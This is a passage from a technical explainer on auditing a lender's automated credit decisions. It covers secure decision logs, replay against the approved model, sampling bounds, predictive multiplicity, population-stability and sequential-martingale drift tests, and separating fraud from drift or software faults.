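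The people who can change the live system should not control the list of approved hashes, or the employee who raises the threshold can register the new settings as approved. The log also needs protection, which Nian and colleagues grade on four levels: no protection, a log that allows only additions, a log in which each entry contains a hash of the one before, and a log with digital signatures that outsiders can verify. Solozobov notes that a classic secure log exposes changes to entries written before a break-in, but cannot stop the intruder from deleting entries or adding false ones afterwards. Protecting a log can add little delay. In one test that Nian and colleagues report, checking an AI agent's actions and signing the records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action.

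### Replaying the decisions

*Replay* means running the logged inputs through the approved model and rules and comparing the results with the decisions made. The auditor should compare the risk estimates as well as the decisions. If the approved model estimates an applicant's risk at 7%, the deployed model estimated it at 3%, and both estimates lead to approval, comparing only the decisions would miss the difference.

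Replay tests only the steps that come after its starting point. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) starts from the stored output of a calculation and reapplies the policy to it. At the lender, that would test the threshold but not the model. Starting from the logged inputs would test the model as well. But if the credit bureau's feed has dropped some debts and the software has logged the blanks as zeros, replay will use the same zeros and reproduce every decision. The auditor can find this fault only by comparing the logged inputs with the bureau's own files.

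Replay also requires the exact model version that was running when the decisions were made. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) points out that a model update can turn down applicants whom the old version would have approved, even if the new version is more accurate on average. If the auditor runs last year's applications through this year's model, many of the mismatches will come from the update rather than from errors in the original decisions.

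Some components give different answers to the same input. If the lender uses a language model to read payslips, a second reading may not match the first. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) solves this by storing each response under a hash of the full request and using the stored response during replay. The auditor can then check what the lender did with the income figure, though not whether the language model read the payslip correctly.

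Replay through approved code also reproduces any mistakes in that code. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* describes a program that calculates how much property a bankrupt person may keep. Rerunning it reproduced all its published figures, including those that conflicted with its own later results. If the lender's approved software compares $20,000 with the sum paid out after fees, replay will match every time. To catch such mistakes, someone who has not seen the code should write a second program from the policy text alone.

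The two programs should also agree on the intermediate steps. In a tax case from the same paper, the program counted a dependent father twice and left out the taxpayer's own allowance. The mistakes cancelled out, giving the correct total of $4,000.

### Sorting the mismatches

Each cause of a mismatch tends to leave its own pattern.

| Cause | What the auditor sees | Where to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
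| Version | Replayed risk estimates differ from the logged ones | Deployment records and hashes |
| Data feed | Logged inputs differ from the supplier's data | A fresh copy of the supplier's files |
| Threshold | Risk estimates match, but decisions differ within one band of risk | The settings file and its history |
| Override | The log shows a system decision and a different human one | The stated reason and the approver's authority |
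| Unexplained | No consistent pattern | The individual case files |

If someone at the lender has raised the threshold from 8% to 10%, replay shows it. The risk estimates all match, but the lender accepted 6,600 of the later month's applications and would have accepted only 6,000 under the approved rules. All 600 mismatches are approvals with an estimated risk between 8% and 10%. Overrides by loan officers would probably be scattered across a wider range of risk estimates, with an officer's name attached to each.

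When several causes are possible, the auditor can replay the applications with one live component at a time. If the approved model with the live threshold reproduces all 600 extra approvals, the threshold accounts for them.

The threshold would not account for all the extra defaults, however. At an average risk of about 9%, the 600 loans would produce about 54 early defaults. If the other 6,000 still defaulted at 4.0%, the 600 would have to produce 116, so an auditor who stopped at the threshold would leave more than 60 unexplained.

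An override is not a violation if the policy allows it and the right person approved it. To check, the auditor needs the system's original decision as well as the final one. Solozobov's format requires both whenever someone overrides a model, along with the time, the reason and a coded identity for the person responsible.

### What a sample can prove

A computer can replay all 10,000 applications, but people have to read the payslips and the reasons for overrides, so auditors check a random sample of cases. If a share *p* of all cases violates the policy, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases include no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n* when the sample contains no violations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons judging whether a technique is safe, and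 credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

With no violations in 300 random cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that the violation rate is at most about 1%. At the lender, a 1% rate would mean 100 violations a month. If a fault affects 0.1% of cases, or ten applications a month, a sample of 300 would miss it about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). For a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor would need about 3,000 cases.

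The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they miss half, finding no violations in a sample of 300 gives an upper bound of about 2% instead of 1%. If they miss none and find one violation, the upper bound is about 1.6%.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of replay software. *CT-PrepAgent* (2026), which describes a system for preparing medical scans, tested replay on nine unchanged decisions and nine with an altered input, plan or output. The software accepted every unchanged decision and rejected every altered one. But even if the nine alterations had been a random sample of everything that can go wrong, this result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 28%.

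A sample from the log also excludes decisions that were never logged. The auditor should look for gaps in the sequence numbers and match the log against the lender's accounts, since every loan paid out should have a logged decision.

### Borderline cases and matched pairs

Faults in rules often affect only cases near a limit, so auditors also take a separate sample there. Suppose the lender deducts a 3% fee, and its software wrongly applies the income rule to the sum paid out. The error affects requests from $20,000 to about $20,600. If 40 of the month's 10,000 applications fall in that range, a random sample of 300 has about a 30% chance of including none of them. If the auditor instead draws 50 cases from the 400 applications for between $18,000 and $22,000, that chance is less than 1%. Auditors still need the random sample to estimate the violation rate for the whole portfolio.

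The auditor can also build pairs of test cases that differ in a single field. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* used this method on software that checks whether an AI agent has scheduled requests correctly. The instructions allowed at most one hour between consecutive requests. The software accepted both a schedule with a one-hour gap and one with a two-hour gap, because its limit for that type of task was 24 hours.

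At the lender, one pair of fictitious applications might request $19,999 and $20,000, and only the larger request should trigger an income check. Another pair might differ only in the applicant's sex, and the estimates should be identical. The auditor should run these tests on a copy of the system, but must first confirm that the copy's hashes match those of the live system. Paired tests find faults only in the rules that the auditor thinks to test.

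### What a record must hold

The information needed for replay is usually spread across several systems. At the lender, the model's software may log the risk estimate, the rules software the threshold, and the loan officers' software the override. Solozobov searched for formats that would combine this information and found more than 25 for logging automated decisions, but none covered everything an investigator would need.

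Chandrasekaran recommends that each record identify the input, model version, estimated probabilities, threshold and final decision, and that the policy have its own version number. An auditor can then tell a changed threshold from a changed model, and can replay old decisions under a different policy version to see which would change.

Solozobov's format lets firms keep fuller records for riskier decisions. Its ten compulsory fields include the decision, whether anyone overrode it and the time, but not the inputs, the model version or the settings. A lender that kept only this minimum could not replay its decisions. Solozobov also advises storing personal data as hashes. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a payslip figure is the one the model received, but can't feed the hash into the model. The lender would have to keep the original figures somewhere secure, although privacy law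 pushes firms to delete personal data they no longer need.

*Brain API* (2026) compares a simple log of acceptances and rejections with a full decision record, using six questions an auditor might ask, such as which alternatives the system considered and why it rejected each one. The log was enough to answer two of the questions, and the full record was enough to answer all six. The researchers also worked out the correct choice in all ten decisions from the full records alone. This was a small test of their own system, and it shows only that each choice followed from the recorded verdicts. An auditor would still need the policy to know whether those verdicts were right.

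EU law requires logs but specifies little about their contents. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the AI Act's article on logging lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) concludes that a log can meet the literal requirement and still not support a finding about whether human oversight was possible. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which Mondaq reports now apply from 2 December 2027.

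Firms will have to keep these logs for at least six months. The imaginary lender's blind period is also six months, so if it kept logs only for the minimum time, it would delete them just as the outcomes arrived.

Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes a draft international standard that includes a model of the information to log. Neither this standard nor its European counterpart was final as of June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

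### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two equally accurate models can still decide many individual cases differently, because they make their mistakes on different people. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. If a validator rebuilds the lender's model from the same data and the copy refuses some people the lender approved, those refusals are not evidence of a violation. This is another reason to replay decisions through the approved model itself.

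*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement with a *conflict ratio*, the share of similarly accurate models that side with the minority on a case. If 70 of 100 models would approve an applicant and 30 would refuse, the ratio is 0.3. An even split gives the maximum of 0.5. On a well-known dataset about reoffending, the researchers compared more than two million similarly accurate decision trees and found some disagreement about 52% of the people. That figure exaggerates the problem, since a case counted even if only one tree dissented. In the experiments on employment data, models up to ten percentage points worse than the best also counted as "similarly accurate".

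Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement. Their models of prisoners' risk of reoffending agreed on individuals much more often than in the theoretical worst case. For the remaining disagreements, they found it effective to give each prisoner the lowest risk any model assigned. A lender could hardly use that rule, because it would have to approve every applicant whom even one model rated safe.

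Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend sending contested cases to a person. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that disagreement is greatest near decision boundaries, so most of these cases at the lender would have an estimated risk close to 8%.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) tested a similar approach on models that judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. A case went to review when the models' combined prediction was uncertain or changed when the input was slightly altered. About 40% of wrong predictions escaped review with one model, about 25% with three, and about 15% with 100. Some errors will always escape, because the models can all agree on a wrong answer.

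A contested decision can still comply with the lender's policy, which is to follow the approved model. An applicant whom that model puts at 7.9% is entitled to the loan even if half of the alternative models would lead to a refusal. But a high conflict ratio is a reason to ask whether the policy should rely on the model alone for such cases.

### When the policy or the reference answer is wrong

A mismatch may also be the auditor's own mistake. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, published in November 2026, audited nine public benchmarks (sets of test cases with reference answers) and found errors in the answers. One set of tax cases included an instruction to enter zero if a subtraction gave a negative result. The program that produced the reference answers omitted this step. In one case it carried forward −$1,090, which turned a $703 tax bill into a $387 refund. Correcting the error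 changed 27 of 300 reference answers. A program that an auditor writes from the lender's policy could contain a similar error, so the auditor should reread the policy before calling a mismatch a violation.

An auditor can find some inconsistencies without knowing the correct answers. The same paper found 279 groups of cases with identical inputs but conflicting labels, 780 records in all, in a benchmark of policy violations. An auditor can likewise search the lender's log for identical applications that received different decisions from the same version of the system. Either at least one of the decisions is wrong, or the log omits a fact that distinguished the applications.

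Sometimes the policy doesn't give a clear answer. Suppose an applicant takes out two loans of $12,000 on the same day. The lender's rule requires an income check at $20,000 but doesn't say whether to add the loans together. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* distinguishes errors that the sources clearly resolve, answers that depend on an assumption, and answers that remain open. An auditor can do the same. Where the policy and the facts determine the answer, the auditor corrects the test and reruns it on the logged decisions. Where the answer depends on how the policy is read, the auditor reports the number of violations under each reading. The auditor leaves the remaining cases out of the violation rate and reports how many there are.

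When a policy has two reasonable readings, the policy's owner should choose between them, because an auditor who chose would be writing the rule and then enforcing it. The owner should put the choice in writing, and it should apply to later decisions. The auditor should not count earlier decisions as violations merely because staff chose the other reading.

### False inputs, bad policies and hidden behaviour

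Replay detects only departures from the approved system. It does not flag an approval based on an overstated income, or a biased policy that the software applies correctly.

A model could in theory also contain hidden behaviour that no feasible testing would find, so an auditor must check where the model came from as well as what it does. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes the full lineage of models and datasets among its record-keeping checks. With that record, the lender's auditor can trace the running model back to its training data and the people who built it.

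## The statistics of detecting change in a running model

A lender can follow its written policy in every case and still make worse decisions than before, because its applicants or the economy has changed. Replay would not reveal this, so auditors also compare the current period statistically with the reference period.

An auditor can compare inputs, risk estimates and decisions immediately, but needs outcomes to measure error rates or check calibration, such as whether about 5% of borrowers with an estimated risk of 5% default. At the imaginary lender, the wait for outcomes is six months. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that has to wait 12 months to count its defaults. In the meantime, the bank checks whether its customers still resemble those whose data it used to build the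 model.

### The population stability index

The most common measure for this check is the *population stability index*. An analyst divides the scores into bands and compares each band's share of cases in the reference period, *r*, with its current share, *c*. The index is the sum over all bands of (*c* − *r*) ln(*c*/*r*). Each band adds zero if its share has not changed and a positive amount otherwise.

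Suppose the lender sorts applicants into five bands by estimated risk, each with 20% of applicants at validation.

| Band | Reference share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 22% | 0.0019 |
| 5 (safest) | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |

The index is 0.030. By convention, a value below 0.1 needs no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 should be investigated, and a higher value may require rebuilding the model. The lender would therefore take no action.

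But chance alone would hardly ever produce an index of 0.030. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) quotes a formula for the value that the index exceeds only 5% of the time when nothing has changed. With *n* cases in each period, that value is 2/*n* times the 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution, which is 9.49 for five bands. With 10,000 applications in each period, it is about 0.002, far below 0.030, so the lender's applicants have almost certainly changed.

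Neither 0.002 nor 0.1 measures whether the change matters. If the 8% limit falls between bands 2 and 3, the lender approved 60% of applicants at validation and now approves 67%, or 700 more loans a month. The index would reach 0.1 only if the same pattern of change were about 1.8 times as large, with approvals near 73%. If a change in scores caused the lender's observed rise in approvals from 60% to 66%, it was probably too small to reach the customary threshold of 0.1.

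The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one period. It can miss changes in the inputs that cancel out in the score, for example if applicants' incomes rise while their repayment records worsen. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore recommend checking each input as well as the score. They also suggest measuring the overlap between the two periods, which is easier to explain. The overlap is the sum, across all bands, of the smaller of the two periods' shares. At the lender it is 93%, so 7% of applicants have in effect moved to another band.

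### Where 0.1 and 0.25 come from

Potgieter and colleagues trace both thresholds to E. M. Lewis's 1994 book *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, which also gave the index its name. Lewis used them in an example and did not derive them from a statistical test or from the cost of a wrong decision. Other fields have adapted them. For example, *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2.

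Fixed thresholds work badly for small portfolios. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases in ten bands from an unchanged population, the index still reached 0.25 in about 24% of them. They also object that it almost never reached 0.25 with 500 cases and a true index of 0.1. This is less of a fault, since a large sample should give a value near the true one. It means only that 0.25 is too high a threshold for anyone who considers a shift of 0.1 serious.

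Their alternative lets a bank state how far any band's share may move before it reacts. This is a better starting point, but their recommended tolerance is a fraction of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the portfolio grows. With their settings and the lender's 10,000 cases, the tolerance is about 0.3 percentage points per band, and the lender's shift scores more than 20 times the method's threshold for replacing the model. The lender would do better to work out which shift would change its losses or approvals by an amount it cares about, then check that its sample is large enough to detect that shift.

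### Comparing whole distributions

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. At validation, 40% of the lender's applicants were in the two riskiest bands, and now 33% are. This 7-percentage-point gap is the largest at any cut-off. If nothing had changed, the largest gap would exceed about 1.9 points only 5% of the time.

Large samples make this test too sensitive to be a useful alarm on its own. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a portfolio whose share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each period. The test gives a *p*-value of 0.15%, meaning that a gap this large would occur by chance only 0.15% of the time. Yet the stability index is just 0.0001, and few lenders would care about the difference.

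The test assumes that cases are independent and that their values have a natural order, as incomes do but application channels (branch, online or phone) do not. The test also examines one variable at a time, so it would miss a change in how variables combine. For example, the lender's applicants might have the same spread of ages and the same spread of incomes as before, while the youngest now report the highest incomes.

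A classifier can detect such combinations. The auditor mixes 10,000 old applications with 10,000 new ones, trains a model on half of the mixture to tell old from new, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, its accuracy will be close to the 50% expected by chance, and will reach 51% or more only about 2% of the time. The test cases must be separate from the training cases, since a flexible model can memorise the latter. The auditor must also remove anything that reveals the date, such as the version number of the application form, or the classifier will separate the periods perfectly without revealing anything about the applicants.

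### What input monitors cannot see

In a pure concept shift, such as a downturn that makes the same kinds of borrower default more often, the input distribution P(X) does not change. The lender's model calculates its estimates from X alone, so the distribution of the estimates, and of the decisions based on them, does not change either. The stability index stays near zero, and a classifier cannot tell old applications from new. A more sophisticated test would not help, because the data it receives have the same distribution as before. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of such a change in which a monitor that used only inputs raised no alarm, while one that also used outcomes did.

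Input monitors can also raise an alarm when nobody's risk has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier. The alarm is still useful because the scorecard now overstates these applicants' risk, but the auditor has to find the cause before choosing a remedy.

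### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Several methods try to estimate a model's current accuracy before outcomes arrive. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that no method can do this for every kind of change. Even with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, a method needs a further assumption that determines the new P(Y|X).

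The choice of assumption can greatly change the estimated default rate. At validation, half the lender's borrowers were tenants, and they accounted for three-quarters of defaults. Suppose tenants now make up 55% of borrowers. Under covariate shift, tenants and homeowners keep their old default rates of 6% and 2%, so the overall rate rises from 4.0% to 4.2%. Another common assumption is *label shift*, in which the share of defaulters changes but tenants remain 75% of those who default and 49% of those who repay. The default rate would then have to be about 23% for tenants to make up 55% of borrowers. The auditor cannot tell which assumption is right from the data, which are the same in both cases.

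Reweighting also requires the old and new cases to overlap. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tried to reweight old data for four classifiers that screen prompts sent to language models. For three of them, a simple model separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. Every old case then received the minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect.

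Garg and colleagues propose estimating accuracy from the model's confidence. If the model was right on 90% of validation cases, the auditor finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceeded. If only 84% of new cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 84%. In tests on images and text, the estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But the method assumes that the relationship between confidence and accuracy hasn't changed. If the lender's applicants overstate their incomes, the model may become more confident that they will repay while it is wrong about more of them. The estimated accuracy would then rise as the true accuracy fell.

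More recent work states such assumptions explicitly but still relies on them. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) provides a method that provably detects deterioration under certain assumptions about how the data changed. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives an alarm that stays within its false-alarm limit but can be slow to react, because it uses a cautious lower bound on a quantity that is already a lower bound. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that existing methods typically assume a source for the shift they reproduce, such as a new population or corrupted data.

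In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) test from inputs alone whether failures in physical systems, such as power grids, exceed a tolerated rate. Their guarantee holds only if safe cases and unsafe cases each keep the same profile in the model's internal representation after conditions change. When they deliberately broke this assumption, the test's decisions stayed correct as long as the violation was smaller than the safety margin. Their setting is easier than lending because a grid's operating conditions determine whether it stays stable, whereas two borrowers with identical application forms may behave differently.

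### Why monthly tests raise false alarms

If nothing has changed, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests have a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of at least one. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that with daily tests, a false alarm within the year is almost certain. If the lender tests 20 inputs every month, it runs 240 tests a year and should expect 12 false alarms.

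The simplest correction is to divide the 5% equally among the tests, which allows about 0.42% for each of twelve. This works only if the lender fixes the number of tests in advance. For monitoring without an end date, the lender could allow 5%/[*t*(*t* + 1)] for the test in month *t*, since these amounts add up to 5% over an unlimited period. But the allowance falls from 2.5% in the first month to 0.03% in the twelfth, so later changes have to be much larger to trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, add that naive corrections are too cautious when tests share data, because they ignore the dependence between the tests.

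Another option is to set the alarm threshold by experiment. Leong ran a monitor on 50 streams with no shift, applying the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the most recent scores, and set the threshold so that few streams crossed it. On new streams with no shift, the monitor raised an alarm in 2.0% to 9.5% of cases, depending on the classifier. This limit on false alarms applies only to streams of the tested length, and Leong found that false alarms became 5.4 times as common when the traffic was more varied than in the calibration data.

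### Measuring evidence as winnings from a bet

Sequential tests remain valid no matter how often an auditor checks the results. Many use a *test martingale*, which measures evidence as the winnings from a bet against the claim that nothing has changed.

Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that 4.0% of the lender's loans default early. Each early default multiplies the gambler's money by 1.35 (5.4/4.0), and each other loan multiplies it by about 0.985 (94.6/96.0), which amounts to betting that the rate is 5.4%. If the true rate is 4.0%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain.

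In such a fair game, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, a gambler who always quit at $20 could expect to leave with more than the original $1. An alarm set at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, even if the auditor checks after every loan for ten years. Citing earlier theory, Solozobov reports that any valid method of continuous monitoring that cannot be improved must be built on such a process, one that does not grow on average when nothing has changed.

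In the lender's later month, 356 of 6,600 loans defaulted, and the gambler's $1 would have grown to more than $3 million. At that default rate, the stake would pass $20 after about 1,300 loans. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the expected wait as the logarithm of the alarm line divided by the average evidence per case. In its example, detection takes about 92 cases with a 1% limit on false alarms and 0.05 units of evidence per case. Each of the lender's loans adds only 0.0023 units, because defaults are rare and 5.4% is close to 4.0%, so the lender would need about 2,000 loans for the same limit.

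The bet has to be roughly right about the direction of the change. If the default rate fell to 3%, the gambler would lose money, and the alarm line would not help the auditor detect the change. The baseline also has to be accurate. The lender estimated its 4.0% rate from 6,000 loans, and if the true rate at validation was 4.3%, the winnings could pass $20 even if the rate had not changed since. Leong acknowledges the same problem in a betting test whose reference value was an average of 500 scores.

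*Conformal test martingales* do not need a known rate. The monitor ranks each new case by how strange it looks beside earlier ones. If the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information, every rank is equally likely and nobody can expect to profit by betting on the next one. Prinster and colleagues use simple bets on *p*, the share of cases at least as strange as the new one. A bet on strange cases multiplies the bettor's money by 1.4 when *p* is 0.1 and by 0.6 when *p* is 0.9, so the winnings grow during a run of strange cases.

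Farran applies this idea to calibration by ranking where each outcome falls within the range the model predicted. On simulated streams with no change, the monitor raised a false alarm 3.8% of the time, while four common detectors at their default settings did so more than 90% of the time. However, the monitor does not react to a model that was badly calibrated from the start, and it raises an alarm when calibration improves as well as when it worsens. It may also miss a change that follows a long stable period, because new cases join the comparison group and eventually stop looking unusual.

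The weak point of these methods is their assumption that scores are exchangeable. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a conformal martingale to decide when to adjust forecasts of series such as traffic and electricity use. All 135 of their runs on real data raised an alarm, when about seven would be expected at a 5% false alarm limit if nothing had changed. Real drift might explain some of these alarms, but the whole system also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift, so its own scores were enough to break the assumption. With exchangeable scores, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most one run in 60.

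The lender's applications are unlikely to be exchangeable either, since they vary with paydays, holidays and advertising. Before relying on such a monitor, an auditor should run it on past months that other evidence suggests were stable. If it raises alarms there too, its 5% limit on false alarms is unreliable for this lender's data.

### Alarms only for harmful change

Many changes do no harm. If more of the lender's applicants come from the safest band and the model judges them correctly, the auditor has no reason to intervene. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether the model's *risk*, its average on a chosen measure of loss, has risen by more than a stated tolerance. They calculate an upper bound on the old risk and a lower bound on the new one, and raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The lower bound holds simultaneously at all times,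 so the auditor can check it continuously.

For example, the lender might treat each early default as a loss of 1 and tolerate a rise of half a percentage point. With ordinary bounds that each hold with 97.5% confidence, the old rate was at most 4.5% and the new rate is at least 4.9%. Adding the tolerance to the old rate's upper bound puts the alarm threshold at 5.0%, so the later month does not trigger it, even though the same month gave the gambler more than $3 million. The tolerance and the uncertainty about the old rate account for most of the difference between the two tests. Bounds that are valid at all times are wider, so the lender would need more outcomes to trigger the alarm.

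When conditions keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas track average risk since deployment, but this average can hide a recent deterioration. If the lender's risk had been 4.0% for twelve months and then rose to 5.4%, the average would not pass 4.5% until the seventh month at the higher level. Starting a new test at each time point can shorten this wait, although a system with many tests will eventually raise a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the change raises the loss, so small rises still take longest to detect.

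*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses the winnings from a bet to detect when risk exceeds a fixed threshold. The method limits false alarms without requiring the auditor to know what kind of shift to expect. It guarantees that the monitor eventually detects a violation, but does not limit how much money the lender might lose before then.

Outcomes are often expensive to obtain as well as late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number an auditor needs by using a second model to predict the missing outcomes and a small set of true ones to correct its errors. Suppose the second model predicts that 4% of the lender's unchecked borrowers overstated their income. Staff then verify 300 of these borrowers, chosen at random, and find that 8% overstated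 it, whereas the model had predicted 3%. The corrected estimate is 4% + (8% − 3%) = 9%.

The limit on false alarms holds no matter how bad the guesses are, but bad ones delay detection. Methods that use no true outcomes lack this protection and must assume that the model is well calibrated, which Zhang and colleagues consider difficult to verify. But the correction works only if the checked cases are representative of the rest. If staff check only applicants who already look suspicious, the estimate will be too high.

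### A change in level or in ranking

Defaults can rise while a model's ranking of borrowers stays intact. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates the ranking from the number of defaults by taking that number as given and examining which loans defaulted.

Suppose the lender's model puts one borrower's risk of default at 5% and another's at 1%. The first borrower's odds of default are then about five times the second's, so if exactly one of them defaults, the chance that it is the first is 84%. That chance stays the same if a downturn doubles both borrowers' odds, but it would be 50% if the model's estimates no longer had any connection with default. Xu extends the calculation to thousands of loans and multiplies the monthly results together to form a sequential test, which has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

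Xu tried the method on 1.3 million US mortgages from the finance company Freddie Mac, with models that predict which borrowers will repay early. Analysts often track such models by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen loan that was repaid early has a higher score than one that was not. When Xu simulated outcomes with the link between score and outcome held fixed, the simulations reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in AUC in the development period and 70% in a later test period. The uncertainty is wide, with a range of 48% to 100% for the second figure, but a fall in AUC in one month does not necessarily mean the model has got worse.

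In the later period, which began in January 2016, the number of early repayments moved outside Xu's tolerance by January 2018. The main test of the link between score and outcome never raised an alarm. A more sensitive test detected a weakening of the link in April 2018, for a model that nobody had updated since 2015. That finding is less certain because the test guarantees only an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm. Xu recommends adjusting the model's overall estimate if only the level has moved, and reviewing the model itself if the link has weakened.

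### How late and missing outcomes slow detection

The bet on the lender's defaults passed $20 after about 1,300 loans, or six days of lending, but the lender does not learn the outcomes of those loans for six months. By then it has made about 40,000 more loans at the higher default rate, which lead to about 550 more early defaults than a 4.0% rate would. A faster test could shorten this delay by at most a few days. Sequential tests can use outcomes that arrive late and in batches, and their limits on false alarms still hold.

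Counting outcomes as they arrive creates a further error. The lender can record a default as soon as a borrower falls three months behind, but it cannot confirm that a borrower avoided early default until six months have passed. After four months, every loan with a known outcome is a default. The auditor should either wait until all of the month's loans are six months old or compare them with the reference loans at the same age. Comparing the shares that defaulted within four months can give an early warning, as long as borrowers who default do so about as quickly as before.

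Because of selective labels, the lender may never learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and without those outcomes it cannot detect that its model has begun to refuse too many good borrowers. If its policy allowed, it could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. It refused 3,400 applicants in the later month, so a 1% sample would be 34 loans. If the true default rate among refused applicants rose from 12% to 16%, a bet on that change would need about 430 loans to pass $20. Making that many loans at 34 a month would take more than a year, and the last outcomes would arrive six months later.

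## Telling exploitation from drift and from faults

A statistical alarm shows that a model's data or results have changed, but fraud, economic change and software faults can all produce the same figures. Statistics alone therefore cannot establish that anyone acted deliberately. To find the cause, an auditor needs outside evidence, such as pipeline records, payslips or applicants' reactions to a new rule.

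### Why identical data can have different causes

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* separates the facts about a case from the values that a system records. Its example is a music-streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because subscribers listen less, or because software fails to match some subscribers with their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros. More subscribers will leave in the first situation, but nobody's behaviour has changed in the second.

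The researchers simulated both situations and estimated the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, without using current outcomes. One method assumes that the subscribers themselves have changed. Its average error was 0.01 when subscribers had changed and 0.16 when the matching had failed. Another method assumes that only the recording has changed. Its average error was 0.05 when the matching had failed and 0.41 when subscribers had changed. An auditor could tell which method to trust from a log of the failed matches, but not from the recorded listening figures.

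A lie looks the same statistically as a recording fault. If a borrower who earns $45,000 states $60,000, the recorded income rises while the actual income stays the same. Pipeline records can show that the software stored what the borrower typed, but showing that the statement was false requires a payslip or similar evidence.

Evidence raises the odds of fraud only to the extent that it is more likely under fraud than under an innocent explanation. If the data are equally likely under both explanations, even a million cases leave the odds unchanged. Suppose an auditor starts with odds of 1 to 9 and finds a sign that is three times as likely under fraud as under an innocent explanation. The odds become 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. A second sign that merely reflects the same fact should hardly change the odds further.

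Monitors built to catch attacks have the same problem. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) reports that changes in both genuine and fake recordings set off alerts. *USAD* (2026) separated a mild natural shift in images from one known type of attack almost perfectly, but a lender rarely knows in advance what a fraud will look like. Searching for unusual cases may not work either, because manipulated inputs need not be outliers, particularly if manipulation is common or each change is small (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, *Who's Gaming the System?*, 2024).

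### Splitting the lender's defaults

The imaginary lender verifies income only for loans of $20,000 or more, so its auditor compares defaults on either side of that limit.

| Loans | At validation | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Under $20,000 | 3,000 loans (50%), 5% default | 3,960 loans (60%), 7% default |
| $20,000 or more | 3,000 loans (50%), 3% default | 2,640 loans (40%), 3% default |
| All | 6,000 loans, 4.0% default | 6,600 loans, 5.4% default |

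With the new mix of loans and the old default rates, the overall rate would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 3% = 4.2%. The change in mix accounts for 0.2 points of the 1.4-point rise. The other 1.2 points come from the two-point rise in the default rate on small loans, which now make up 60% of the total.

All of the worsening is in the segment where nobody verifies income. This is consistent with borrowers overstating their incomes, but it does not prove fraud. For example, people who take small loans may have lower savings, so a downturn could hurt them but not people with larger loans.

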